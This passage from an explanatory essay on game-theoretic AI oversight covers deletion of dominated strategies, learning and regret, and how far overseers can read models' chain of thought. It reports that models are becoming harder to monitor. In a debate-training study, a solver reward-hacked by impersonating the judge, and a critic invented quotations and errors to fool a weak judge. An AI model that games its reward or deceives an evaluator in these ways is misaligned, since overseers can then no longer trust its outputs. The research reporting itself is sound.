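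Levels of reasoning differ from rounds of deletion. In the game with numbers from 50 to 70, deletion removes the odd numbers one at a time, starting with 69, but never removes an even number. The best reply to 70 is 68, the best reply to 68 is 66, and so on down to 50, whose best reply is 70. All eleven even numbers are therefore rationalizable, including the choice of a player who doesn't reason at all.

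The two are more closely related in the public good example, where deletion leads to truthful reports. A level-k player's choice survives k rounds of deletion, so the bound on misreports after k rounds applies to that choice. With three players and γ = 0.475, the bound is 0.86 at level 3 and still 0.60 at level 10, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Can an overseer read these beliefs?

Peer scoring requires the overseer to know what each type of AI system believes about the others, and Ollár and Penta's payments require at least an average. The most direct source of information about these beliefs is a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering.

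Zhang and Sarkar had a separate model read the players' reasoning and record what each player expected its opponent to do. The players' choices almost always matched these expectations when the prompt gave the opponent's level, but often did not when the players had to rely on noisy past choices.

Such a reading can miss the effect of a model's uncertainty. The study recorded the number that each model expected its opponent to name, but the best reply also depended on how sure the model was. When the opponent was at level 9, for example, the models usually recognised that it would most likely name 52. The study counted 50 as the right reply, but the models named 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Naming 50 yields 50, plus a bonus of 24 if the opponent names 52, while naming 70 guarantees 70. Naming 50 is therefore better on average only if the opponent names 52 with a probability above 5/6 (about 83%).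 Under the formula that generated the opponent's choices, that probability was at most about 76%, so 70 was the better choice for a player who allowed for the randomness in those choices.

In the auction experiments, a model's plan was good evidence of what it would bid but poor evidence of why. When a plan named an amount, the bid nearly always matched it. Reminding models that a bid doesn't determine the price improved their bids, but none of the 600 plans that followed the reminder repeated the point. Asking models to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that mentioned worst cases from 2% to 43% but hardly changed the bids.

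Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring models' written reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warn that the method is imperfect and may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on pre-release tests, that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that some of these changes are happening faster than AISI anticipated.

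This matters for any mechanism that needs accurate readings. One example is the menu of rewards for a biased monitor, where even a small misreading of the actor could make the outcome worse than having no monitor. Beliefs are probably harder to read than intentions to misbehave, because a model can act on a belief about its opponent without writing it down.

### Can learning replace reasoning?

Players can also reach the result of the deletion procedure through experience, without working out what others will do. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1991 that *adaptive* learners eventually play only strategies that survive the repeated deletion of strictly dominated ones. Roughly, a learner is adaptive if it eventually plays only strategies that do well against some mixture of what the others have done recently.

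A strictly dominated strategy does worse than some alternative against every mixture of the other players' strategies, so adaptive players eventually stop using it. Once it has disappeared from recent play, any strategy that did well only against it does badly, and players stop using that as well. Each stage of learning removes the same strategies as one round of deletion. With finitely many strategies, the process ends.

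Suppose a scheme audits reviewer A and rewards reviewer B for agreeing with A. A learns from the audit to be honest, and B then finds that honest filings bring a larger reward. B doesn't have to know how the overseer rewards A or believe that A is rational. But learning guarantees no more than deletion does. Under the plain agreement rule, where deletion removes nothing, two adaptive reviewers may learn to file "sound" every time.

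Some learners don't meet Milgrom and Roberts's condition. Low regret means only that no single strategy, used in every round, would have earned much more, so a learner with low regret may still use strategies that the first round of deletion removes. Suppose two reviewers, A and B, each earn 1 whenever their reports agree. A can also file an honest report late, but this is strictly dominated because it always earns 0.1 less than filing the same report on time. If both reviewers file honestly in odd rounds and falsely in even rounds, and A's honest reports are always late, A earns 0.95 on average. Any single strategy would have agreed with B only half the time and earned at most 0.5. A therefore has no regret, even though it uses a dominated strategy in half of all rounds.

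A stricter measure, *swap regret*, is the amount a player could have gained by replacing one of its strategies with another wherever it used the first. A would have gained 0.1 each time it filed late by filing on time instead, so a learner with low swap regret must rarely file late. Low swap regret eventually leads to repeated deletion, but it may take a very long time.

To see why, suppose that each strategy to be deleted is worse than its replacement by 0.1 if the opponent avoids the strategy deleted in the previous round, but can be better by as much as 0.9 if the opponent uses it. If swap regret is at most 0.0001, a player uses a first-round strategy at most 0.1% of the time. The limit rises to 1.1% for a second-round strategy and 11.1% for a third-round one, and there is no useful limit for a fourth-round one. This is a worst case, and real learners may do better. But to guarantee one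 more round of deletion, regret has to be about ten times smaller. If average regret falls with the square root of the number of training rounds, as it does for many learning methods, each extra round of deletion takes about a hundred times as much training.

An overseer who relies on training therefore has as much reason to avoid long chains of deletion as one who relies on the players' reasoning.

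### What has debate training shown?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested learning in an actual debate. They trained a Google Gemini model to play both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which argues that the answer is wrong. A weaker model, which stays the same throughout training, votes eight times on whether the answer is correct. The solver's main reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is the remainder. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

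Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, a behavior researchers call *reward hacking*. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its responses contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed close to its peak.

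That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on the fact that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. This matters because an overseer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

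The experiment supports the theory's assumption that trained players respond to their rewards. Some critics had instructions to confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both groups learned the same adversarial behaviour because they had the same reward. In another test, the solver was prompted to give wrong answers but learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal acquired in training.

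But the rewards didn't make the critic honest. It often objected to minor ambiguities in the wording of a problem, and late in training it seldom conceded that a solution was right. With a weakened judge, it invented quotations and errors, and the judge often believed them. Giving the solver a second speech helped the weakened judge, but the solver also used that speech to make exaggerated accusations against the critic.

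In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing long critiques. A limit of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but it also made subtle errors harder to explain. Kenton and colleagues expect that debate training will teach models to exploit the judge unless the designer imposes restrictions of this kind. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver's accuracy improved but the critic learned to mislead the judge with false objections.

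Knowing the truth turned out to be a different skill from convincing the judge of it. Kenton and colleagues found that the critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. This is a problem for any guarantee that assumes the honest side can convince the judge, however accurate the debaters' beliefs about each other are.

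Kenton and colleagues also checked whether the solver and critic had stopped improving against each other, by matching each with versions of the other from slightly earlier or later in training. The solver improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%, and they showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that play had settled down, but it doesn't show that either player had found a best reply, since an untried strategy might have done better.

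The choice of opponent also mattered. In preliminary trials, training the solver against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training it alone. Kenton and colleagues didn't test their debaters against opponents from a separate training run, or measure what the debaters expected of each other. The solver and critic were two roles of one model, so each had the same knowledge and abilities as its opponent. An overseer who pairs systems from different developers can't assume that, and a critic that has learned to find one solver's errors may miss another's.
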